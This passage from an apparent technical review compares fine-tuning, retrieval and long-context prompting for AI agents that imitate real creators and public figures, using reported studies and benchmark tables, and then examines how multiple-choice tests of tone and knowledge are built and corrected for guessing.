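The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it. The second remedy was to train only the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. The model learned the format and kept its old facts, but learned almost no new ones. Low-rank adapters, which most builders of role-playing agents use, did little by themselves to preserve old facts.

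Training only the attention layers looks attractive to a builder who wants fine-tuning to supply the creator's tone and retrieval to supply the knowledge. But the experiment used a simple question format, and a person's manner of speaking may be harder to learn by training only those layers. Self-distillation could also limit the change in tone, because it penalizes departures from the earlier model's predictions.

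An easier precaution is to mix familiar facts into the training data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the key names in a question, and that adding a small amount of known material late in training largely restored it. In the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), however, training on new individuals quickly damaged knowledge of earlier ones, and replaying old material helped only partly.

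### How much text a person has to supply

Shi and colleagues measured how imitation improves with data. They split each person's messages into conversations at gaps of more than six hours, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a low-rank adapter to produce each real reply from the messages before it. The replies averaged about 20 tokens, and the preceding conversation averaged more than 500. Training cost less than five dollars.

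The training sets contained 500 examples, 4,000, or everything available, which averaged 13,000. People who knew the person being imitated then chatted for three minutes and judged whether they were talking to that person or a machine. They also rated how human their chat partner seemed, from 1 to 7. Conversations covered either general topics, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, or personal ones, such as a favourite holiday. All three models in the table had a system for retrieving memories.

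| Training examples | Judged to be the person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| 4,000 | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| All (about 13,000) | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |

Fine-tuning on 500 examples was enough to match the best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed 25 percent of the time when given a sample chat and the same memory system. The improvement from 500 examples to the full set is well beyond chance. The individual increases along the way are less certain, because each percentage has a standard error of four to five points.

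Surprisingly, nearly all the improvement in ratings came on personal topics. Ratings hardly changed on the general topics, which Shi and colleagues had meant to isolate style. With more messages, the model may have absorbed more facts or learned to bring up memories more naturally. The larger sets also included older messages, going back as far as 2015, while the smallest set went back only to 2023. Some of the extra examples may therefore have taught the model a style the person had since dropped.

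The fine-tuned models changed the subject or reversed an opinion in mid-conversation more often than the prompted ones did. One said that it had skipped an insane number of classes and then, two messages later, that it hadn't skipped any. Shi and colleagues suspect that the models learned these sudden jumps from the training data, in which friends often respond to events around them that the earlier messages don't mention. The jumps seemed more frequent with full fine-tuning than with low-rank adaptation, but Shi and colleagues didn't measure this.

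Replies to comments pose the same risk for a creator's agent because they often refer to a video or the day's news. A builder can reduce the risk by adding the post or video under discussion to x. The problem is mostly absent from MindEcho's dialogues because GPT-4 wrote each question to fit its answer.

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning can capture tone comes from work on literary authors. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the copies to write the passages from the descriptions. In the test, the models and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote short excerpts in an author's style from the same kind of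 description. The writers also judged excerpts other than their own, without knowing which were by AI. A second group of judges was made up of 516 college-educated general readers.

The main measure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. A value above 1 favours AI.

| Judges and criterion | Prompting, odds ratio | Fine-tuning, odds ratio | Pairs won by the fine-tuned model |
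|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, likeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Expert writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, likeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the percentages because a choice for one excerpt is also a choice against the other. If the AI wins 74 percent of pairs, its odds are about 2.8 and the human's are about 0.35, a ratio of about 8. Even so, the expert writers did reverse their preference after fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases against prompted models, and the AI text in 62 percent after fine-tuning.

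Prompting was a reasonably strong baseline here, since the prompt contained 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. Fine-tuning removed the assistant's voice. A commercial detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts as AI writing and only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The two sets of excerpts also differed in other ways, since the prompted ones came from three models and covered 50 authors.

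For creators, the study is evidence only about tone, because the prompt specified the content and the models did not have to supply the author's views. The models beat trained writers at imitating how an author sounds, but the study does not show that they matched the author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount an author had written and the model's success. This seems to conflict with the results for private messages, but the quantities are very different. Judging by the training costs, the amount of text per author ranged from about 0.9 million to 11 million tokens. At 20 tokens each, 13,000 messages contain about 260,000 tokens of the person's own words, and 500 messages contain about 10,000. Returns may diminish somewhere between the two ranges. A creator with only a few dozen short videos probably still gains from every extra one.

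### Training on reasoning as well as replies

The methods so far train a model to go straight from question to reply. *ThinkPersona* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which the model first works out how the person would see the question. GPT-4 read transcripts of 1,201 YouTube interviews and extracted facts about each person's background, values, relationships and life events, and about how those events had affected them. It stored the facts as triples, each made of two items and the link between them, for instance that being an actor influenced a goal. Together, the triples form a graph of the person's life.

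Two models then held an interview about each graph. The interviewer was a Llama model fine-tuned on 12 hours of conversations by professional user researchers, and the interviewee was DeepSeek-V3. For each question, DeepSeek-V3 retrieved the relevant part of the graph, wrote out its reasoning about the question and the person's character, and then answered. This produced 23,401 samples, each containing a question, reasoning and an answer. Sixteen people checked 20 of the conversations and approved 86 percent of what they judged.

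Cai and colleagues fine-tuned one shared Qwen2.5-7B model on these samples. The prompt describes the person, so the model can play people who were not in the training data. ThinkPersona's training is meant to teach the model how to reason from whatever life the prompt describes, whereas Li and colleagues' shared adapter had to store a thousand people in its weights.

In the consistency test, each model played 25 people kept out of training and answered 12 questions from the interviewer as each person. A judge model then split the replies into separate facts. With ThinkPersona, 5.98 percent of the facts contradicted the person's record, compared with 6.35 percent for the same Qwen model without fine-tuning and 7.83 percent for GPT-4. The gain over the Qwen model without fine-tuning is smaller than the variation between runs, and ThinkPersona repeated slightly fewer known facts than that model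 (8.85 percent against 9.35).

Contradictions rose to 14.64 percent when Cai and colleagues left the reasoning out of the training samples, and to 13.78 percent when they generated the samples without the graph. Both figures are more than double the rate for the model with no fine-tuning. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that training on answers alone makes a model contradict the record more often. It also suggests that reasoning from the person's recorded life can reverse that increase, but not bring contradictions much below the rate without fine-tuning.

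On a personality test with established characters, ThinkPersona matched 77 percent of their traits, compared with 71 percent for the untrained model. It matched every trait for 41 percent of the characters, compared with 35 percent for the untrained model. These last two percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 characters, in which case they differ by a single character.

None of this measures whether the agent sounds like the interviewee. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the answers in the training samples, so training teaches the model DeepSeek's phrasing, not the interviewee's. A builder with a creator's real replies could keep the graph and the reasoning but use the creator's own words as the final answer, though the reasoning would still be a model's guess at why the creator said them.

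## Retrieving what the person said, and combining it with fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model has to produce a creator's opinions from its weights, and models trained on interviews often got the details wrong. With retrieval, software looks up what the creator said and puts it in the prompt, so the model only has to read it and reply in the right voice. This can still fail if the software picks the wrong passage or the model makes poor use of the right one.

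### From a question to a passage

MindEcho used about the simplest retrieval possible. Xu and colleagues cut each creator's material into chunks of 500 tokens, roughly 375 English words, and embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. For each fan's question, only the best-matching chunk went into the prompt, which also contained the creator's profile and an instruction to give priority to the retrieved text.

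The usual measure of a match is the cosine, q·p / (|q||p|). To get q·p, the software multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The embeddings that Li and colleagues used for InterviewSim contain 1,536 numbers and all have length 1, so the cosine equals q·p. In an example with two-number embeddings, suppose a question about washing your face in the morning has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). A passage about over-washing at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage about perfume at (−0.6, 0.8) scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the software picks the passage about over-washing.

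A high score means only that the passage is about the same subject as the question, so it may not contain the answer. A creator may spend a minute describing the usual advice before criticizing it, and the chunk may end before the criticism begins. The formula also doesn't account for dates, so a video from three years ago can score higher than last week's correction.

Retrieving only one chunk makes such accidents more serious. Xu and colleagues report that each creator's material has a length of about 300,000, presumably in tokens. If so, one chunk is a six-hundredth of what the creator said, or about half an average video.

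Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, provide a check on these settings, although they tested memory for long conversations and documents in general, not imitation. Their system cuts the text into chunks of 256 tokens and finds the 128 closest to the question by cosine similarity. A second model, the reranker, then reads the question with each of those chunks and selects the best 15. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, the system scored 48.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of 2,071 questions.

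Varying the chunk size from 128 to 1,024 tokens made no significant difference. Keeping only one chunk lowered the score by 11.7 points, and removing the reranker lowered it by 3.9. The score was nearly the same for all tested numbers of chunks from 5 to 60, but fell by 14.6 points with 120. If these results carry over to creators, MindEcho's 500-token chunks were a fine size, but it should have used more than one.

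### Similar answers or long runs of interviews

MindEcho compares a question with passages of a monologue. Interviews allow a closer comparison because they also contain questions. For InterviewSim, Li and colleagues compared each new question with those a public figure had already answered, and put the most similar ones in the prompt with their answers. They also tried sequences of question-and-answer pairs in date order, regardless of subject, and a mixture of 50 similar pairs and the 50 most recent.

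The test used GPT-4.1, 100 public figures with more than 1,000 earlier pairs each, and 30,355 questions from later interviews. Three judge models scored the replies separately. The table gives their scores in the order GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Pairs in the prompt | Contradictions (%) | Personality similarity (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the name | 7.1 / 19.9 / 16.3 | 71.0 / 71.8 / 79.4 | 85.9 |
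| 100 most similar | 6.3 / 14.9 / 12.6 | 78.4 / 75.6 / 84.0 | 87.7 |
| 100 in date order | 6.1 / 16.2 / 13.8 | 74.8 / 72.8 / 82.4 | 87.3 |
| 500 in date order | 5.7 / 12.7 / 10.8 | 75.6 / 68.0 / 70.8 | 88.5 |
| 1,000 in date order | 5.7 / 12.4 / 10.4 | 75.6 / 70.2 / 69.8 | 89.3 |
| 50 similar and 50 recent | 5.8 / 14.3 / 12.5 | 77.4 / 74.2 / 84.0 | 87.5 |

Using 1,000 pairs in date order instead of 100 similar pairs lowered the contradiction rate by 0.6, 2.4 and 2.1 points, and all three reductions were statistically significant. The people being imitated had an average of 1,375 earlier pairs each, so a run of 1,000 contains most of what the person had said. When asked about a sister, the agent can then draw on an answer about childhood holidays that a similarity search would have missed. Going from 500 pairs to 1,000 did not significantly reduce contradictions further, and it doubled the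 prompt from about 45,000 tokens to 90,000.

Similar answers did better on personality. They beat the run of 1,000 by 14.2 points in Gemini's ratings and 5.4 in Claude's, but the 2.8-point lead in GPT-4o's ratings could be chance. Oddly, in Claude's and Gemini's ratings, an agent with 1,000 of the person's real answers in its prompt resembled the person less than one that had only the name. Li and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps so many facts in the prompt led the model to write more informative and less expressive replies, but nobody has tested that.

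The mixture scored almost as well on personality as 100 similar pairs, and two of the judges found slightly fewer contradictions with it. It would suit a creator who changes their mind, because half the prompt always comes from the latest material.

Choosing similar answers also reduces the amount of text needed. By GPT-4o's scores, ten similar pairs did slightly better than 100 random ones on all three measures of free replies. Content scored 3.46 out of 5 against 3.38, contradictions were 6.5 percent against 6.9, and personality similarity was 77.0 percent against 76.0. With 100 similar pairs, the content score rose only to 3.52.

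Retrieval helps most when the person has already answered nearly the same question. Li and colleagues sorted the test questions into four equal groups by their similarity to the closest earlier question. In the most familiar group, adding 100 similar answers to the prompt raised the content score by 0.45 to 0.67 points over giving only the person's name, depending on the judge. In the least familiar group, the gain was 0.14 to 0.24 points, and one judge found slightly more contradictions than with the name alone. When the earlier answers don't cover a question, the model's answer is a guess. In one case, the real person reported a daily intake of about 800 milligrams of a substance, while the agent, with 100 similar answers in its prompt, gave a figure between 100 and 250.

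Followers who write to a skincare agent will often ask about products the creator has never mentioned. An average over interviews probably overstates how much retrieval would help them, because the same topics keep coming up in interviews.

### Retrieving how someone reacts

Some comments can't be answered by looking up facts. If a follower of a finance influencer writes only "Hindsight", facts about the stock market don't determine how the influencer would reply. Peng and colleagues designed SIBPersona for such cases. It keeps three separate stores of notes about the influencer, one for facts, one for speaking habits and one for reactions. It records each reaction as a triplet of situation, internal state and behaviour.

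A model first reads each post with its comments and replies and selects which of the three stores, if any, the post could contribute to. A second model writes the notes and attaches the real exchanges that support them. The number of notes depends heavily on the model used. From the same influencer's history, GPT-5.2 wrote 6,064 facts, 1,410 speaking habits and 970 reactions, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2,307, 407 and 703.

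When a new comment arrives, the software compares the comment's embedding with the notes in each store and takes the three closest from each. For reactions, it compares the comment only with the situation, since the feeling and behaviour are what it has to find. Keeping the stores separate guarantees that three reactions reach the prompt, even where facts outnumber reactions six to one. The model then writes its reply from the nine notes, a profile of 50 to 100 words, the post and the comment.

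When a follower commented "Hindsight", the agent replied that it would feel much better once the follower started losing money on stocks. Peng and colleagues print this reply but not the notes behind it, so the notes described here are guesses. The store of facts might return something about how the influencer picks stocks, and the store of habits might return a taste for short replies. The useful note would come from the reactions, and might describe a follower mocking a post, the influencer's irritation, and a sarcastic comeback.

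In the real exchange, the influencer had just told the follower not to read the post. Peng and colleagues count SIBPersona's reply as a success, and it was closer to the real one than the other agents' replies in that it was short and sarcastic. An agent with only a profile told the follower to check the dates in the influencer's app. An agent with nine similar exchanges in its prompt, but no notes, politely invited the follower to keep watching and verify the results. But the influencer had only brushed the follower off, whereas SIBPersona's reply expressed pleasure at the thought of the follower's losses. A finance influencer would have good reason to object to that. A note that records "sarcastic comeback" doesn't specify how nasty the comeback should be.

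Sarcasm in the comment itself causes a different error. Another follower remarked that picking 20 or 30 stocks a day must be hard work, since it would be difficult not to hit a winner. The influencer told the follower to stop watching if they didn't like it. SIBPersona's agent replied as if the remark were sympathetic, saying that its eyes were getting blurry from all that stock picking. The comment's embedding probably resembled those of friendly comments, so the software retrieved the wrong kind of reaction.

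A judge model gave the scores below, which are out of 100 and averaged over five influencers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both the notes and the replies. The prompt lengths are averages over six influencers and count only the added material.

| Material added to the profile | Speaking style | Reaction | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.0 | 68.5 | 0 |
| Summarised memories, from the IMPersona system | 45.5 | 71.1 | 1,973 |
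| Nine similar exchanges, word for word | 57.1 | 72.4 | 594 |
| SIBPersona's nine notes with their exchanges | 61.1 | 75.8 | 1,631 |

The influencer's own exchanges account for most of the improvement in style. Adding nine of them raised the score by 15 points, and SIBPersona's notes added another 4. On reactions, the notes helped almost as much as the exchanges. Three people who had worked with one of the influencers also rated replies, giving SIBPersona an average of 3.68 out of 5 and the plain exchanges 3.67. They rated only 30 comments, so they could easily have missed a small advantage. The judge model compared the replies with reference notes in SIBPersona's own format, which may have favoured SIBPersona.

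Peng and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, this time across all six influencers. Without the triplets, the style score fell from 61.6 to 57.8 and the reaction score from 76.0 to 73.4. When they removed only the internal states, the scores fell to 60.3 and 75.4, drops small enough to be due to chance. The model's guesses about the influencer's feelings therefore matter little in short replies. Knowing what the influencer tends to do in such a situation matters more, though the experiment may exaggerate how much more. Each triplet comes with real exchanges, so removing three triplets also removes several samples of the influencer's wording. That could explain why the style score fell more than the reaction score.

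Bao and colleagues found a much larger drop in score, 19.6 points, when their system stored separate facts extracted by a model instead of the original chunks of text. The score fell most, from 47.7 to 15.4, on tasks that require learning from worked examples, which the extraction may have lost or broken up. SIBPersona avoids some of this damage by keeping the original exchange with each note.

### Four versions of one model

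Xu and colleagues tested retrieval and fine-tuning separately and together on the same 14-billion-weight Qwen2 model. These are its percentages of correct answers on MindEcho's multiple-choice questions:

| Version | Knowledge | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 30.57 | 49.88 |
| Profile and retrieval | 55.25 | 68.41 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.89 | 78.93 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 73.91 | 89.15 |

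On knowledge, retrieval alone added 24.68 points and fine-tuning alone added 29.32. If the gains were independent and simply added up, the model with both would score

30.57 + 24.68 + 29.32 = 84.57

The agent with both retrieval and fine-tuning scored 73.91, about 10.7 points less than if the two separate gains had added up in full. On tone, it scored 89.15, about 8.3 points below the 97.46 that adding the gains would give. The gains overlap because fine-tuning had already corrected some of the answers that retrieval would have corrected.

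Retrieval produced a smaller gain after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had already learned much of the creator's knowledge, which it had, but it also had fewer wrong answers left to correct. Measured by the share of errors it removed, retrieval was no less useful after fine-tuning. It removed 36 percent of the unmodified model's knowledge errors and 35 percent of the fine-tuned model's. For tone errors, the share rose from 37 percent before fine-tuning to nearly half after it.

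The results also depend on the model. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's knowledge score by 41 points, from 29.83 to 70.80, but raised Qwen2's by only 25. GPT-4o with retrieval and no fine-tuning came within about three points of the complete MindEcho agent on knowledge and one point on tone. Part of the benefit of fine-tuning in the table therefore comes from making up for the weaknesses of a fairly weak model. Models that anyone can download and fine-tune have improved greatly since 2024, so a builder who repeated the comparison now might find a much smaller gap between retrieval alone and retrieval with fine-tuning.

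### Supplying the right passage

Xu and colleagues repeated the test to separate bad retrieval from bad use of the retrieved text. This time, they gave the model content from the video each question came from instead of the best match from the search.

| Model | Knowledge, best match | Knowledge, correct source | Tone, best match | Tone, correct source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.13 | 65.93 | 69.27 | 82.24 |
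| GPT-4o | 70.80 | 88.24 | 88.20 | 90.34 |
| Qwen2 14B, unmodified | 55.25 | 63.23 | 68.41 | 80.51 |
| Qwen2 14B, fine-tuned | 73.91 | 89.13 | 89.15 | 92.14 |

The unmodified Qwen2 model got more than a third of the knowledge questions wrong even when given the correct source, so search was not its main problem. The fine-tuned model gained 15 points when given the correct source and finished 26 points ahead of the unmodified model. Better search would have helped the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o a great deal.

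Fine-tuning could have produced this lead by teaching the model to use the text it is given, as the training examples that place an opinion before the question were meant to do. But the model could also have memorised the answers. GPT-4 wrote the training dialogues and the test questions from the same videos, and the fine-tuned model answered 59.89 percent of the knowledge questions without a passage.

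Giving the unmodified model the correct source removed 47 percent of the errors it made with only a profile. If the source had removed the same share of the fine-tuned model's errors, that model would have scored about 79 percent, but it scored 89 percent. Memorised answers and supplied text therefore helped more together than their separate effects would predict. This rough comparison suggests that the model had learned something about using passages.

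The calculation doesn't settle the matter, because a passage can also help a model recall an answer it has only half learned, especially when the training replies repeat the passage's wording. A clean test would leave some of each creator's videos out of training, then supply passages from those videos. If the fine-tuned model still beat the unmodified one, memorised answers could not be the reason. Xu and colleagues report no such test, and builders need the result if they want an agent to handle videos published after training.

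GPT-4o's result of 88.24 percent makes the question less pressing. Without any training on the creators, it came within a point of the fine-tuned model using the passages alone. A stronger model could therefore already do whatever fine-tuning taught the small model about using passages.

### Putting everything in the prompt

A builder can avoid the search altogether by giving the model all of a creator's videos at once. Xu and colleagues tried this with two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.09 percent on knowledge, compared with 70.92 with a single retrieved chunk, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 70.25 compared with 68.50. (If the material really came to 300,000 tokens, some of it must have been missing from Claude's prompt, which could hold only 200,000.)

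That is a very small gain for a prompt hundreds of times longer. The full prompt contained thousands of remarks, and GPT-4o's result with the correct source suggests that a strong 2024 model could have answered many more questions if it had found the right few minutes of video.

Tone benefited more, at least for Claude, whose score rose from 82.91 to 90.45. Gemini's rose only from 85.12 to 86.07. A model can pick up a manner of speaking from almost any part of the archive, without having to find a particular sentence. Claude's tone score was slightly higher than MindEcho's 89.15, although Xu and colleagues conclude that the long prompts performed less well than MindEcho.

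Newer models seem to make better use of long prompts. Bao and colleagues tested models on conversations in which facts change and later answers depend on the changes. GPT-4o-mini scored 29.3 with the whole history in its prompt and 39.3 with retrieved chunks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much more recent model, scored 63.2 with the whole history and 43.2 with retrieved chunks. The same problem arises when a creator recommends an ingredient in one video and withdraws the recommendation in another. A search may return only the first video, while a prompt containing all the videos in order includes the withdrawal, so the model could take it into account. Bao and colleagues' result comes from one benchmark, though, and retrieval beat the full history by a wide margin on other tests of conversation memory.

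### How the methods rank when people judge

MindEcho's questions are multiple choice. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used human judges to compare similar methods on free-form replies. A volunteer contributed about ten years of private messages, which yielded 12,151 conversations and 1.16 million training tokens. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for every method and fine-tuned it with a low-rank adapter, because full fine-tuning had made the model considerably worse.

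Retrieval added up to five items from the message history to the prompt, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.35 and excluding near-duplicates. A variant used A-Mem, which organises the history into linked notes. Both kinds of retrieval were tried with the unmodified model and with the fine-tuned one.

The prompts consisted of 30 everyday questions, such as what news the volunteer had seen lately, and 30 questions about opinions. Seven people who knew the volunteer ranked the replies by how likely they were to be the volunteer's own. These are the results of the pairwise comparisons:

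| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the first method |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with retrieval, against retrieval alone | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuning with retrieval, against fine-tuning alone | 61.4% |
| Fine-tuning alone, against retrieval alone | 60.8% |

Combining retrieval with fine-tuning beats fine-tuning alone, which beats retrieval alone. The volunteer's real replies ranked above all three. The order of the methods is the same as in MindEcho's results for Qwen2, although the data, language style and kind of test differ. However, both studies used small models, and Guo and colleagues studied only one person. The order might not hold for a large model that imitates well from examples. In 2026, Wellyanto and colleagues used prompting and retrieval from personal messages, without fine-tuning, to build an agent that imitates one of them.

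Guo and colleagues also varied how many years of messages the best combination could use. They scored the replies by how closely their wording matched the volunteer's real replies. Scores rose as the history grew from one year to about eight, then levelled off and fell slightly. The oldest messages presumably contain habits and preferences that the volunteer had dropped. A creator's first videos may cause the same problem, which is easy to test by leaving them out.

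### Style in the weights, substance in the passages?

Guo and colleagues conclude that, as a general rule, fine-tuning mainly provides style, retrieval mainly provides substance, and a combination provides both. They found that fine-tuning contributed most on everyday questions and retrieval contributed more on opinions. InterviewSim's results seem to support the rule too, since its fine-tuned models came closer in personality but contradicted the record more often. The rule is attractive because a builder could follow it by using fine-tuning for tone and retrieval for domain knowledge.

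In MindEcho, fine-tuning and retrieval each improved both tone and knowledge, which doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuning supplies tone and retrieval supplies knowledge. Fine-tuning Qwen2 improved both equally, and retrieval raised knowledge by 24.7 points and tone by 18.5. With GPT-4o, retrieval alone raised tone by nearly 28 points. The overlap between training material and test questions may inflate the knowledge gain from fine-tuning, but it can't explain why retrieval improved tone so much.

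The counts of internet slang support the same conclusion. GPT-4 with retrieval used slang 46 times, a fine-tuned Qwen model without retrieval used it 38 times, and the full MindEcho agent used it 71 times. If style came mainly from the weights, the fine-tuned model should have used far more slang than GPT-4.

Even the examples that Guo and colleagues give don't always follow the rule that the fine-tuned model should supply only the phrasing. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model said it liked mysteries and science fiction, while the unmodified model with retrieval named action, fantasy and *The Lord of the Rings*. The combination answered science fiction, "like *Interstellar*", so its preference came from the fine-tuned model.

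In another example, judges ranked replies to a question about big and small cities. The volunteer preferred big cities. The unmodified model with A-Mem leaned the same way, but in the wrong voice, and received the worst average rank, 3.67. The fine-tuned model sounded like the volunteer but avoided the question, saying that both had their appeal, and ranked better at 3.33. This is only one example, but it suggests that human judges reward style even on questions meant to test substance.

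The automatic scores that Guo and colleagues cite in support are also doubtful. Retrieval without fine-tuning had the highest recall, the share of the real reply's words that also appear in the generated one. They take this as evidence that retrieval grounds replies in the person's history. But the replies they print from the unmodified model are much longer than those from the fine-tuned one, and longer replies match more of the real reply's words by chance. Adding the same kind of retrieval to the fine-tuned model lowered its recall.

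Some of InterviewSim's results are exceptions. Putting 100 similar answers in GPT-4.1's prompt raised personality similarity by 3.8 to 7.4 points compared with giving the model only the person's name. That gain was at least as large as the one from separate adapters on the smaller Qwen3 model. The adapters also improved the multiple-choice scores, which measure factual knowledge.

The form of the retrieved text explains these results better than a division between weights and prompt. A transcript or a real reply contains the person's opinion in their own wording, so a capable model can copy both. A summary keeps only the opinion. In SIBPersona's comparison, the summarised memories from IMPersona took up more than three times as much of the prompt as nine real exchanges, yet the people who knew the influencer rated the style of the resulting replies at 2.40 out of 5, against 3.72 with the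 exchanges.

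## Multiple-choice tests of tone and knowledge

Most of MindEcho's scores so far have been percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. These are easy to score because software only has to compare the chosen letter with the answer key. How well the percentage measures fidelity depends on the questions and, above all, on the distractors (the wrong options).

### How GPT-4 wrote MindEcho's questions

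For each video, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the creator's profile and the transcript and asked for ten questions, five on knowledge and five on tone. GPT-4 first wrote a question a fan might ask and the creator's answer, which became the correct option. It then wrote three distractors that had to seem reasonable but clash with the creator's views or way of speaking. The test has 500 questions per creator, or 15,000 in all. Ten questions for each of 300 videos would come to 3,000 per creator, so the researchers must have kept about one in six, but they don't explain how they chose them.

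The health creator who recommends skipping breakfast makes a convenient example. An invented knowledge question could look like this:

*I'm never hungry before work. Should I make myself eat something?*

- A. No. Skip breakfast and give your stomach a rest until lunch.
- B. Yes. Have eggs or oats within an hour of getting up.
- C. Yes, but keep it light. A banana will do.
- D. Yes, or you'll overeat at lunch.

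The correct option is A. A good tone question would keep the opinion the same in every option and vary only the manner:

*I've skipped breakfast for a week and I feel great!*

- A. A whole week, look at you! Didn't I say your stomach would thank you?
- B. Congratulations. Skipping breakfast offers several potential benefits.
- C. Good. Carry on.
- D. What wonderful news! I am so proud of your wellness journey.

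Here A is correct if the creator is chatty and likes to tease.

MindEcho's prompt doesn't separate tone and knowledge this strictly. One instruction covers the distractors for all ten questions and allows them to be wrong in either style or opinion. GPT-4 could therefore write a tone question in which only one option favours skipping breakfast, and a model could answer it correctly from the person's opinion alone, without using tone. The tone and knowledge scores may each partly measure the other ability.

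### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses evenly among four options gets 25 percent right. Suppose that a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest among k options. Its expected score p is

p = s + (1 − s)/k

and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The full MindEcho agent scored 73.91 percent on knowledge, so s = (0.7391 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 65 percent.

| Agent | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected | Tone, raw | Tone, corrected |
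|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 14B, profile only | 30.57 | 7.4 | 49.88 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o, profile and retrieval | 70.80 | 61.1 | 88.20 | 84.3 |
| MindEcho 14B | 73.91 | 65.2 | 89.15 | 85.5 |

The correction leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes clear how little a model learns about a creator's opinions from a profile.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no preference among the options. Language models rarely behave like that. For example, they can be sensitive to the order of the options. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) also questions whether random guessing is the right baseline for language models.

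Counter-intuitive opinions make the problem worse. A model that answers the breakfast question from its own knowledge will probably choose one of the options that recommend eating, so it will do worse than chance. The score of about 30 percent could therefore combine a high score on mainstream opinions with a very low score on counter-intuitive ones. For example, if a quarter of the questions concerned mainstream opinions, a model that got 80 percent of those and 14 percent of the others right would average 30.5 percent. Xu and colleagues don't report the two scores separately, which would show how well the agent handles the views that are hardest to reproduce.

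### Penalties for different mistakes

For InterviewSim, Li and colleagues had a model reduce an interview answer to a single fact and then write three distractors: the opposite of the fact, a near miss that gets one important detail wrong, and a plausible misconception. If the fact were that the health creator skips breakfast every day, the distractors could be that the creator never skips it, skips it only at weekends, or has a protein shake instead. The scheme doesn't suit every fact. One example in the prompts has the answer "No", which has an obvious opposite but no obvious near miss.

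A correct answer earns a reward of +1, the opposite earns −1, and the other two distractors earn −0.5. The heavier penalty makes sense for an agent that speaks for a real person, since reversing someone's opinion is usually worse than getting a detail wrong. A model that guesses evenly among the four options can expect

(1 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = −0.25

A second version of the test leaves out the misconception, so guessing gives an average reward of (1 − 1 − 0.5) / 3, or about −0.17. A reward of zero is therefore better than guessing. In the four-option version, a model can expect zero if it rules out the opposite and guesses among the other three options.

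In the three-option version, adding 100 interview pairs to the prompt raised accuracy from 85.4 to 86.9 percent and the reward from 0.748 to 0.771. Li and colleagues write that the reward separates methods more clearly than accuracy does, but rewards cover a wider range, so the same improvement produces a larger number. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, accuracy rose by 2.25 points and the reward by 1.97.

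The interview pairs also did little to prevent the worst mistakes, in which the model chose the opposite of the correct answer. Adding the pairs reduced these from 6.5 to 6.2 percent of questions, while near misses fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percent, so opposite answers made up a slightly larger share of the remaining mistakes.

Another study better supports the idea that wrong answers contain useful information. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions. They predicted models' answers to further questions more accurately when they considered which wrong options each model tended to choose. However, they estimated what each option reveals from the data instead of fixing the penalties in advance.

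### Other people's replies as distractors

When a model writes the distractors, they may all share that model's voice. Du, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TwinVoice*, avoided this in part of their test by using replies from real people. The test has three parts:

- 2,000 questions concern users of a Chinese microblog. The model reads about 15 of a user's earlier replies and a new post, then picks the user's real reply from four options. The distractors are other users' replies to similar posts.
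- 2,500 questions concern users of the messaging app Telegram, in several languages. The paper describes the distractors as real messages in one place and as GPT-5's work in another.
- 1,187 questions concern characters in eight old novels. A model wrote the distractors as lines for other characters in the same book.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Microblog | Telegram | Novels | Average |
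|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 66.3 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.9 | 77.4 | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9 | 84.4 | 90.2 | 76.2 |

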